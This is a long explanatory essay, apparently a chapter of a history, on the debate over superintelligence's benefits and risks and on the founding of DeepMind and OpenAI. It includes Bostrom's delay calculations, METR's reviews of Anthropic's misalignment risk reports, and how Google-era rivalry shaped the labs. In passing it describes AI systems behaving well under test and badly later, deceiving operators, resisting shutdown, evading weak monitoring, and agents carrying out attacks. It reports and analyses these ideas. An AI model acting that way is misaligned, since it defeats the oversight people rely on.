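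DeepMind's best evidence is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. Finding one shape by experiment can take years, and by 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for about 200 million proteins. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. But the problem suited AI unusually well, because biologists had published well over 100,000 measured structures that a program could learn from. And knowing a protein's shape is only an early step towards a drug.

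The most detailed case for the benefits came from Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024. He described a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and able to work alone for days or weeks. Its developer could run millions of copies, each thinking 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He then considered how much all this intelligence would achieve when other things were scarce, just as extra pilots are little use to an air force that has run out of planes. He listed five things that would still slow progress:

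- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than people can now.
- **People.** Laws, habits and governments change slowly, and a well-behaved AI would not override them.
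- **The laws of physics.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example, and computing needs a minimum amount of energy.

Amodei still expected AI to achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He reasoned that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique. He thought that with enough talent, such discoveries could come ten times as often. The same scientists often make several, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes.

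The CRISPR example is persuasive, but Amodei chose it with hindsight. Nobody in the 1980s knew which of thousands of oddities in bacteria would prove useful, and a country of geniuses would still have to investigate many that led nowhere. Much of that work would take place in laboratories, where living cells limit the pace. Amodei accepted part of this objection, and was very sceptical that AI could fit a century of progress into a single year.

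Testing treatments on people would also take time. Amodei pointed out that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for Covid in nine months, and argued that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. But infections were common during the pandemic, so researchers could soon see whether vaccinated people were catching the disease less often. Showing that a drug slows ageing might take decades. Amodei, who thought human lifespans might double to 150 years, hoped that scientists would find measurable signs of ageing they could use to tell sooner whether such a drug worked.

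He was less confident about wealth. His "dream scenario" was for developing economies to grow by 20% a year, which he said would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in 5 to 10 years. At that rate, his starting figure of about $2,000 a head would rise to about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. China's income per person is about $13,000, so catching up would take about ten years, or longer if the population grew. He also saw no strong reason to think AI would favour peace or democracy, and feared that it would improve propaganda and surveillance, so his essay allows for a future in which AI cures most diseases but also strengthens dictators.

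### How Bostrom weighed speed against safety

If superintelligence could do so much good, delaying it would mean losing some of that good. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, tried to estimate how much. He assumed that an advanced civilisation could settle the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own and has roughly 10^13 stars. If each star supported 10 billion people who each lived for a century, every second of delay would mean more than 10 trillion fewer lives. If people lived as computer simulations instead, the loss would be about 10^29 lives per second.

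Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than developing technology as fast as possible, even though this argument seems to favor speed. A delay loses a few years from a future that could last billions of years, whereas extinction loses all of it. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

Suppose that civilisation will last a billion years if it survives superintelligence, that every year is equally valuable, and that the risk of extinction is 20%. The expected future is then 800 million years. Cutting the risk to 19% raises it to 810 million, so a delay that achieved this would do more good than harm unless it lasted more than 12 million years. On the same assumptions, a two-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by two in a billion.

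Critics have objected that humanity may never be able to settle other stars. That would greatly reduce the number of future lives, but it would have less effect on the trade-off between reducing risk and avoiding delay, which depends on how long civilisation lasts. If people stayed on Earth and died out after a million years, cutting extinction risk by one percentage point would still justify a delay of about 12,000 years.

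The comparison changes much more for someone who thinks morality is mainly about people who already exist. Bostrom noted that such a person has a strong reason to want speed, because during a long delay people alive today would die before the benefits arrived. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75%, die each year. If superintelligence would end ageing, and the risk of extinction is again 20%, a one-year delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by about 0.6 percentage points. A ten-year delay would have to cut it by about 6.5 points.

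Amodei has given similar reasons for wanting progress. He wrote in September 2026 that his father had died of a disease a few years before doctors could cure it, and that he felt the urgency personally.

### Why some people built AI and others called for a halt

Bostrom's argument favours delay only if delay makes the world safer. Someone who stops building AI may leave the work to a less careful competitor. The laboratories' founders generally thought this would happen, while many people who called for a halt thought governments could stop everyone at once.

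In May 2023 Altman, Brockman and Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence* on OpenAI's website. They wrote that AI might exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years, and proposed an international authority to inspect the largest projects, modelled on the agency that oversees nuclear energy. But they thought it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult to stop the creation of superintelligence", because the benefits were so attractive, the cost of building it was falling every year, and stopping everyone might take something like a global surveillance regime.

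Two months earlier, Yudkowsky had called in *TIME* for the sort of ban they thought impractical. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, enforced by military action if necessary. He shared the laboratories' belief that superintelligence was possible and would transform the world. But he expected the first dangerously capable system to kill everyone, whoever built it, so he saw no advantage in a careful laboratory building it first.

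Amodei thinks a careful laboratory can also influence its rivals, which he calls a "race to the top". In a reply to a critic, reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he argued that a company has much more influence if its models are among the best. But a new competitor at the frontier also gives the others a reason to hurry. Whether Anthropic has made the industry safer depends on which effect has been larger, and nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

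People also disagree about whether developers can learn to control a superintelligence by studying weaker systems. Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone effectively or act for long on their own. He wrote that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026 he thought researchers could learn a great deal from the latest models, and he called on the industry to slow down. Yudkowsky expects some of the lessons to fail on the first system powerful enough to escape control, and he thinks developers would not get a second attempt.

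Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". If a two-year delay lowered the risk from 20% to 15%, it would be worthwhile even for someone who counted only people alive today, because a reduction of about 1.2 percentage points would be enough to justify it. Altman agreed publicly that "we need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Hassabis and Musk also supported the proposal, but President Trump rejected it and China's leader, Xi Jinping, called it a "Cold War playbook", as Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

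The proposal would let companies continue to train models, so it falls well short of a halt. Days before it appeared, Anthropic researchers had warned that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*. Some laboratory staff have resigned in protest, though not all of them expect extinction. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and left in 2026, was mainly worried about more ordinary harms, according to Mowshowitz in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*.

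### What the laboratories' leaders have said about the danger

On 30 May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority alongside other ...". The statement gave no probability of extinction and proposed no policy, so people who disagreed about both could sign it.

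The leaders have occasionally been more specific, though they were often talking about different things.

| Speaker | Date | Subject | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, DeepMind | June 2011 | Human extinction within about a year of human-level AI | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2023 | The worst case | "Lights out for all of us" (no probability) |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | October 2023 | Something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation | 10% to 25% |
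| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | July 2025 | AI destroying human civilisation | "Definitely non-zero" and "probably non-negligible" |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | September 2025 | Things going "really, really badly" | 25% |

In a podcast interview, Amodei put the chance of a civilisation-wide catastrophe at 10% to 25%. This included the risk that people, organisations or countries would misuse AI, and such a catastrophe need not kill everyone. He added that if things went well, they would go "really, really great". In 2024, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported his range as the chance that AI "could destroy humanity". Legg said in 2011 that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate of the risk. Hassabis declined to give a number because it would suggest more precision than anyone had.

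These answers show that the leaders took catastrophe seriously, but are poor evidence of how likely it is. None of the leaders derived a figure from data, and there is no comparable event to calculate one from.

### Whether the outcome could be somewhere in between

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known case for a less extreme future in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accepted that AI could change the world as much as electricity had, but expected this to take decades. Factory owners took about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors, because they first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expected hospitals, courts and banks to adopt AI slowly too, especially where mistakes could kill people or break the law.

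They also doubted that machines would far outperform people at many important tasks, because some tasks have a limit that no amount of intelligence can overcome. For example, they predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting world events or persuading people to act against their own interests. They distinguished a system's intelligence from its power, meaning its ability to change the world. A company can give a very intelligent system few permissions, monitor what it does and shut it down automatically if it misbehaves. They argued that a system that followed its instructions with no regard for common sense would fail at minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with an important one.

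The blogger Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They pointed out that doctors, lawyers and programmers had begun using chatbots without waiting for their employers to reorganise. They saw no reason to think human ability was close to the limit on most tasks. They also argued that a system clever enough to recognise a test could behave well on minor jobs and badly on important ones, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn.

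Later that year, members of the two groups published a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built a strong form of AGI, and that such an AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. They therefore disagreed more about whether and when people would build it than about what would follow.

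Events since then have partly supported each side. AI has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, which counts against the idea that machines will struggle to go far beyond the best people. But mathematics doesn't require factories, patients or regulators, so the result is little evidence of how fast AI will spread through hospitals or courts. The attacks by OpenAI's agents showed that companies don't always apply the controls that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. But the attacks did minimal economic damage, as one would expect if small accidents come before large ones.

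Slow adoption is also less of an obstacle inside the laboratories, the part of the economy where adopting AI is easiest. Anthropic can use AI in its own research without another organisation's permission, and METR found that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. If using AI in AI research led to superintelligence, it could do so while most other firms were still learning to use chatbots.

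An outcome between extinction and immense benefit remains quite possible, and the most-cited researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey thought it was the most likely. The extremes are more likely if AI becomes far more capable than people within a few years, because it would then have more power to do harm and good.

### How dangerous are present systems?

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's own *Risk Report* (2026) argued that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act in secret, and very unlikely to be severely misaligned in ways that its tests had missed.

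METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), reached the same overall conclusion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but found much of the reasoning weak. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

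The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing. METR had reached a similar verdict on much weaker models a year earlier. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) again gave limited capabilities as an important reason for thinking the risk was low.

That reason will stop applying if the models keep improving. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic lists, as a limit of its own assessment, the possibility that capabilities will change suddenly as models grow.

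## How the idea reached DeepMind's founders and first investors

Of DeepMind's three founders, Shane Legg had the closest ties to the people who expected an intelligence explosion. He wrote his doctoral thesis on superintelligence, lectured on its dangers, and took Demis Hassabis to the conference where they found their first investor. Hassabis had wanted to build AI since his teens and already believed it was possible. Mustafa Suleyman, the third founder, was more interested in social problems.

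### The circle around the Singularity Institute

In the 2000s the people who took superintelligence seriously were few enough to know one another. They argued on mailing lists and blogs, and from 2009 on LessWrong, a community site Yudkowsky started. His Singularity Institute ran a conference called the Singularity Summit, where they could meet established scientists and rich investors. Legg (2008) noted in his thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, that the 2007 speakers included Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, and Peter Thiel, co-founder of PayPal.

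Legg, a New Zealander, had trained in mathematics and then worked as a software engineer, mostly for American AI companies. One of his bosses was Ben Goertzel, who later surveyed AGI researchers with Baum. In 2003 Legg began a doctorate in Lugano, Switzerland, under Marcus Hutter, who had developed a mathematical theory of the most intelligent agent possible.

The Singularity Institute followed this theory closely and listed one of Hutter's papers among its core readings. Legg called the institute perhaps the leading organisation working on safe AI, though he noted that none of Yudkowsky's writings had appeared in mainstream peer-reviewed journals. Legg's work gave the institute's circle some of the academic standing it lacked. After he finished his thesis, he won a $10,000 prize from a Canadian organisation with the same name as the institute.

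### A mathematical definition of intelligence

Hutter called his ideal agent AIXI. It considers every computer program that could have produced what it has observed, and treats shorter programs as more likely. It then chooses the actions that should earn the most reward. Nobody can build AIXI, because it would need infinite computing power. But Hutter proved that it eventually behaves as well as possible wherever a general-purpose agent can learn to do so. Legg used AIXI as a theoretical model of a superintelligent machine.

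Legg and Hutter also used the theory to define intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). In words, intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In symbols:

**Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)**

Υ is the intelligence of an agent π, and the sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the agent's expected reward in that environment, from 0 to 1. Each environment has a weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates it, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones. An environment that needs 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

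A specialist that earns the full reward in one 10-bit environment and nothing anywhere else scores 1/1,024. A generalist that earns half the reward in each of ten such environments scores five times as much. A chess program therefore gets a low score however well it plays.

Under this definition, the human level isn't special, so it makes sense to talk about a machine far above it. The definition also separates intelligence from goals, because an agent gets a high score by earning whatever rewards each environment offers. Bostrom later relied on the same separation for his orthogonality thesis.

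The definition has serious weaknesses. No program can calculate K for every environment, and Legg accepted that turning the measure into a practical test would take more work. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are better, as a justification for the weights. If the problems people care about are mostly complicated, a machine with a high score might not be much use to them.

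Legg also proved that any real program able to predict every pattern up to a given complexity must itself be complex. Beyond a certain level of complexity, mathematicians cannot prove that a particular program has this ability. These results count against the hope that one short, elegant algorithm would produce AGI, and fit better with Hanson's emphasis on specific knowledge.

### What Legg's thesis said about danger

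Legg discussed the future in the last chapter of his thesis. He wrote that the title was "deliberately provocative", because superintelligence was almost taboo among researchers. He claimed only that nobody could rule out someone building it soon.

Part of his case was about hardware. A crude estimate put the human brain at 10^16 operations a second, and the fastest supercomputer of 2008 could already do 10^15. He thought that if the estimate was a hundred times too low, a fast enough machine would be about ten years away. He suggested the software might come from a practical version of AIXI, a simulation of the brain or artificial evolution. He also mentioned neural networks among a dozen techniques that might suddenly improve.

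His argument about danger takes up less than three pages. He wrote that once someone had convincingly demonstrated general intelligence in a machine, somebody would "for sure" build a much larger one soon afterwards, and Good's intelligence explosion would follow. He reasoned that humans dominate the Earth because of their intelligence, so a more intelligent machine would be enormously powerful. Such a machine could bring unprecedented wealth or "some kind of a nightmare scenario".

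Legg concluded that people should start preparing even if the probability was small. He reasoned that societies had taken centuries to accept principles as basic as racial and sexual equality, so they could not expect to work out quickly how to live with superintelligence.

In 2008 Legg was worried because an intelligent machine would be very powerful and nobody knew what it would do. He didn't argue at the end of his thesis that it would resist being switched off, deceive its operators or gather resources. A 2026 tianpan.co summary of a Hassabis biography attributes that more specific warning to the thesis, but Omohundro and Bostrom developed those arguments.

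### The Halloween talk

By 31 October 2009 Legg was willing to describe how superintelligence might arrive, and roughly when. *Machine super intelligence* (Wood, 2009) had announced his talk at Birkbeck as a free public meeting. The talk lasted about two hours and was mostly technical. Legg described MC-AIXI, a simplified version of AIXI that could run on an ordinary computer. It had learned to play noughts and crosses and a version of Pac-Man, and to solve small mazes, without any built-in strategy.

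His last slide was about the early 2020s. According to Wood, who chaired the meeting, it listed three assumptions:

1. Desktop computers that could do a petaflop (10^15 calculations a second) would be widely available.
2. Researchers would have powerful algorithms that explained and reproduced deep belief networks, an early type of neural network with many layers.
3. Neuroscientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from rewards.

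Legg concluded that many groups would then be working on AGI modelled on the brain. Some would get promising results, and the owners of the largest supercomputers would let them use machines a thousand times faster than the desktops. But he expected there would still be no practical theory of Friendly AI, so people would be able to build a superintelligence before they knew how to make one safe.

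The evidence for the third assumption was thin. Legg had asked several researchers whether they would understand the brain's reward system before 2020. They typically said they would, long before then, but scientists are often too optimistic about their own field.

The scenario also shows how Legg expected AI to get from the human level to far beyond it. Good had started with a machine that already surpassed everyone, whereas in Legg's scenario people run a program almost as intelligent as a human on a much bigger computer. The program wouldn't have to rewrite itself, but its intelligence would have to increase a great deal with computing power, and Legg later acknowledged that it might not.

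Wood considered two ways to respond. Researchers could switch from AGI to Friendly AI, but he thought this would be very hard to arrange because they worked independently in many countries. Or everyone could hope that AGI would take longer than Legg expected, which Wood thought reckless. Legg responded differently, by helping to start a company to build AGI the following year.

### How Hassabis and Legg came together

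Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), describes Hassabis and Legg bonding in 2009 at a lecture about the danger of superintelligence. Mallaby talked to Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' page on the book, so the story may well come from Hassabis's own memory some fifteen years later.

The lecture could have been the Halloween talk, though nobody has established that it was. The year and subject match, and Birkbeck is next to University College London (UCL), where Hassabis and Legg were both researchers. But Wood didn't mention Hassabis in his announcement or his account of the talk, and Legg could easily have given a similar lecture at UCL. TIME reported only that the two met while Legg was working at UCL in 2009.

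Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and then a video-game designer before he founded a games studio, Elixir, in 1998. According to Millicosm's *Book Review* of the biography, writing rules for computer-controlled characters convinced him that hand-written rules would never produce powerful AI. After the studio closed, he studied neuroscience at UCL and finished his doctorate in 2009. He wanted AGI mainly as a tool for understanding the universe.

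Suleyman, a friend of the Hassabis family, had helped found a telephone helpline for young Muslims and worked on human rights policy for the Mayor of London. He wanted AI to be useful in places such as hospitals. Millicosm doubts that he ever believed in a machine that would transform all life on Earth. The founders therefore agreed to build AGI without sharing one view of what would come after it.

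Legg told TIME that he often talked to job applicants about how soon AGI might arrive and how dangerous it could be, to see how they reacted. Many thought the idea was "completely bonkers". These conversations probably gave DeepMind a staff who were more comfortable with the belief than most AI researchers were. They may also have put off some people who would have challenged it.

### Legg's 2011 interview

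In 2011, when DeepMind was about a year old, Legg explained his views in written answers to Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong contributor who was emailing researchers a standard set of questions about AI risk. Kruel told them he was not a journalist and was conducting an informal interview for a community blog, according to LessWrong's *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*. Legg was therefore writing for readers who already knew the subject, and he had little reason to expect that newspapers would quote him years later.

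When asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction, Legg replied that it depended on the definitions. He continued, "Eventually, I think human extinction will probably occur", and added that technology would probably play a part. Without the word "Eventually", this sounds like a prediction that AI will soon kill everyone.

But Legg said that extinction within a year of human-level AI was very different from extinction within a million years. Extinction within a million years would not be surprising, since a typical mammal species lasts only one or two million years. For the year after human-level AI, he said he didn't know and gave the estimate already quoted, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%".

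NZEdge's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*, which reposts part of a 2017 Business Insider profile, is also misleading because it ends Legg's quotation at the comparison between a year and a million years. It leaves out the percentages, so readers can't tell that Legg thought the near-term risk might be as high as 50%.

His other answers also mixed alarm with uncertainty. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered disease close behind. He thought the people who built a human-level AGI would probably also make it much more intelligent, and that it might then start to improve itself. Self-improvement, he said, "could be very fast, could be impossible", because even the best algorithms might gain less and less from extra computing power.

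Kruel also asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI safe before trying to build AGI. Legg called this a chicken-and-egg problem. Nobody agreed on what intelligence was or how a human-level machine would work, so he thought purely abstract work on safety would be "very shaky". This was the closest he came in the interview to explaining why he would help to build AGI when it worried him so much. One objection is that researchers can study how an AGI might work without trying to build one. Legg's approach also assumes that they will learn how to control the machine before it becomes too powerful, which his own Halloween scenario gave reason to doubt.

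He also worried about publicity. He thought people paid too little attention to the risk, but feared that companies and governments might start an arms race if they began to panic in secret.

### Thiel, Tallinn and Musk

DeepMind needed an investor who would pay for years of research with no product at the end. In August 2010 Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, where Hassabis struggled to say "AGI" on stage. According to Millicosm, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel.

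Hassabis knew that Thiel had played chess as a boy, so he began by telling him that the game was so rich because the bishop and the knight were finely balanced. Thiel invited Hassabis to his house the next day to hear about the company, Mallaby recalled in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*. An account on tianpan.co sets the chess conversation at Thiel's house.

Mallaby said Thiel paid about $2 million for half the company, which would have valued DeepMind at about $4 million. Hassabis accepted because he had nobody else to ask. Thiel wanted the company to move to Silicon Valley, but Hassabis persuaded him to let it stay in London.

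Thiel seems to have been attracted by how few people believed in AGI. A LessWrong *Book review* of the biography gives the project's contrarian nature as one reason he invested. It also reports that by late 2012 he had lost interest in investing more, because AI had become too expensive and too mainstream. None of these accounts suggests that he invested to make superintelligence safer.

In 2013 DeepMind tried to raise $65 million. Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, had agreed to lead the round but pulled out, according to tianpan.co. DeepMind raised just over $25 million, including $13.6 million from Horizons Ventures of Hong Kong and $9.2 million from Founders Fund, which still took part. Mallaby said that Thiel's partners kept asking where the product was, and that Hassabis thought the question absurd when he was working on the biggest invention in history. The same argument had earlier been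 enough to secure a $2 million investment, but it did not persuade the partners to lead the much larger round.

Jaan Tallinn, who had debated AI risk with Karnofsky, became a DeepMind investor and adviser, and he was much more concerned about the danger. He told Edge that he had sold his Skype shares in 2005. At a physics conference in Copenhagen in August 2011, he said he had no doubt people would soon create an AI superior to humans, and that it might wipe them out. He wished more people would think about the risk, according to Backreaction's *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011). Given this concern, he probably wanted to influence how DeepMind handled safety, though he wasn't discussing his investment in that talk.

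Elon Musk met Hassabis through Thiel, who had also invested in Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Musk said he was working on the most important project in the world, because people could escape to Mars if something went wrong on Earth. Hassabis replied that a superintelligent AI could build its own rocket and follow them. According to Mallaby, Musk was silent for a long time, then said he wanted to work on AI too.

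Musk bought a small stake in DeepMind. In June 2014, after Google had bought the company, he told CNBC that he had invested to keep an eye on AI, not to make money. But he had already tried to buy the whole company himself. Hassabis turned him down, partly because Musk didn't have enough computers.

### Hassabis's single-project plan

Hassabis wanted the world's best AI scientists to build AGI together in one careful project. In passages quoted in the LessWrong *Book review*, Mallaby wrote that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd" but shared its view that such a project was the safest way to build AGI. Mallaby called this the "singleton" scenario. Bostrom had used the word for a world in which a single authority makes the most important decisions, while Hassabis's plan was about who would build AGI.

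The reasoning was that competing laboratories would have to hurry, because if one spent six months checking that its system was safe, another might overtake it. A project with no serious rivals could stop whenever it found a problem, and could keep dangerous discoveries secret.

Hassabis's talk of finishing the work in a bunker was part of this plan. He imagined taking an elite group of scientists to a secluded research centre to work only on safe superintelligence. Mallaby traced the idea to the secret laboratory in New Mexico where scientists designed the first atomic bombs, and to *Ender's Game*, a novel about a brilliant boy the military trains on a space station to save humanity. Hassabis had read the novel during his doctorate and identified with its hero. The research centre came up in conversation from time to time, which suggests he took the idea seriously but had not worked out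 the details.

He liked the comparison with the atomic bomb. He told Mallaby that DeepMind's first office was close to the crossing where the physicist Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction, which was fitting because "we are the new Manhattan Project". But the bomb's history is not very encouraging for his plan. The United States spent far more than any start-up could and had wartime secrecy laws, yet the Soviet Union, with the help of spies, tested its own bomb four years after the first American test. A four-year lead might be enough if AGI became superintelligence within months, but rivals would have time to catch up if the transition took a decade.

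A single project would also give a few people enormous power. Everyone else would have to trust them to recognise when the system was becoming dangerous, to stop in time and to share the benefits. Hassabis thought scientists were the right people to run the project, but others had no particular reason to agree that the scientists at DeepMind should run it.

The plan also depended on other capable people joining DeepMind or staying out of the field. To raise money and recruit staff, Hassabis had to convince people that AGI was possible and would matter more than any other invention. But anyone he convinced might try to build it without him, as Musk did in 2015 when he helped found OpenAI.

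## How fear of Google's AI led to OpenAI

In early 2015 Sam Altman ran Y Combinator (YC), which invests in startups. Google had two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, and had bought DeepMind the year before. By December Altman and Elon Musk had founded OpenAI to compete with them. Musk's lawsuit later made public the emails that show their reasoning.

### Altman's posts of February 2015

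Altman published two posts about AI on his blog that February. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. He made Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument in plainer language: a machine might kill people without hating them, because its goal needed the resources they were using. He compared this to people washing their hands without wishing bacteria any harm.

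Altman was unsure how fast AI would improve. Progress might look slow and then "all of a sudden go vertical", or it might be so gradual that people barely noticed. He called progress a double exponential, because human programmers and faster chips were improving AI exponentially and self-improving software would do the same, but he gave no data for this. In the simple takeoff model, a double exponential eventually outgrows the case where p = 1 but falls behind any case where p is above 1, so intelligence grows enormously but never becomes infinite. Altman also thought it hard to have a strong opinion on whether such machines were ten or a hundred years away.

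In the second post he asked governments to regulate AI. He wanted a new US agency to watch for groups building superhuman AI, and he wanted companies to show regulators periodically what their systems could do. Beyond a certain point, developers might have to work on computers cut off from all networks, and a person might have to approve each round of self-improvement. He doubted that these rules would prevent anything except accidents. He thought US companies were too far ahead for a little regulation to let another country build the machine first, as some people feared. He thanked several people for reading drafts, "especially" Dario Amodei.

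### The email of 25 May 2015

Three months later, Altman suggested to Musk that YC, which he ran, start a "Manhattan Project for AI", in an exchange reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. He had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He hoped to recruit many of the top 50 or so researchers, and a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

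The email is only a few sentences long, but the argument needs five premises:

1. Nobody can stop people from developing AGI.
2. Google will probably build it first if nobody else tries.
3. It would be worse for Google to build it than for the new project to.
4. The new project has a real chance of winning.
5. Competing with Google will not make AGI much more dangerous.

Governments might have slowed AI down, even if Altman was probably right that nobody could stop it for ever. He had asked for roughly that in February, but on 24 June he suggested holding back a letter about regulation until the new laboratory was under way. *Book review* points out that countries more hostile to each other than the United States and China have signed treaties to limit nuclear weapons. But in Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), Hassabis said that rules for AI work only if most nations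 agree to them, and that international cooperation seemed to be declining. An agreement might have been easier in 2015, when few groups were trying to build AGI, but Altman and Musk built a laboratory before anyone had tried to reach one.

Google did lead in AI research. As late as January 2018, it had submitted 83 papers to a leading deep-learning conference, while Berkeley, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and MIT had each submitted 20 to 30. But Musk overestimated how close Google was to AGI. He wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10% within two or three years. He later underestimated OpenAI. In December 2018, four years before it released ChatGPT, he put its chance of mattering at 0% unless it changed dramatically.

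### Musk's quarrel with Larry Page

Altman gave no reason in his email for preferring someone else to Google. Musk's main reason was that he had come to think Larry Page, Google's co-founder and chief executive at the time, didn't take safety seriously enough. The two had been close friends, and Musk used to stay at Page's house in Palo Alto and talk with him about AI late into the night.

Their best-known argument took place at Musk's 44th birthday party, a three-day event in California's wine country. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) dated the party to July 2015. Page said that people would eventually merge with machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would then compete for resources until the best won. Musk answered that the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital forms of life, and Musk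 later described the insult as "the last straw".

If that date is right, the quarrel can't have led to OpenAI, because Musk had already agreed to Altman's plan in June. His biographer Walter Isaacson dated the quarrel to 2013, early enough to have influenced him. Even if the later date is right, Musk was worried about Google before the party, since he had tried to buy DeepMind himself in early 2014.

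Page's view was a good reason to worry, because someone who doesn't mind machines replacing people has less reason to prevent it. But Hassabis and Legg ran DeepMind, and both took the danger seriously. Musk complained that Hassabis would have too much power. In February 2016, he told Brockman and Altman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". This description was hostile, but it had some basis in Hassabis's single-project plan. Musk also called Hassabis an evil genius, and according to *Book review*, his evidence was that Hassabis had once worked on a video game called *Evil Genius*.

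OpenAI's founders wanted a more careful laboratory to build AGI first, in case Google was careless. They also wanted several laboratories of similar strength, so that Google wouldn't become too powerful. They often didn't distinguish between these two goals, although the second could be met even if none of the laboratories was more careful than Google.

### Whether a second laboratory made AI safer

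The weakest part of Altman's argument is the assumption that competing with Google would not add much danger. A simple calculation shows how much depends on it. Let g be the chance that Google causes a catastrophe if it builds AGI first without a serious rival, n the chance that the new laboratory does so if it wins, and w the chance that it wins. Let h be the extra risk from haste, whoever wins. The new laboratory lowers the total risk only if:

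**w × (g − n) > h**

Suppose the risk is 20% if Google wins and 10% if the new laboratory does. If each is equally likely to win, the new laboratory lowers the risk by five percentage points, so it does more good than harm only if the haste it causes adds less than five points. If it has one chance in ten of winning, the haste must add less than one point. A laboratory that is likely to lose is therefore hard to justify on these grounds, because it can make the leader hurry but has little chance of overtaking it.

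The calculation leaves out the danger of one group having too much power. A rival can reduce that danger without winning, as long as it stays close behind. This is a better argument for OpenAI, but it holds only if takeoff is slow enough that a laboratory a few months behind can still limit the leader's power.

The founding of OpenAI made cooperation harder. DeepMind had set up a safety board of outsiders, which met at Musk's company SpaceX in August 2015. Musk and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, both attended. According to Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, as quoted in *Book review*, the two men listened to DeepMind's plans and then used what they heard "to double-cross" Hassabis.

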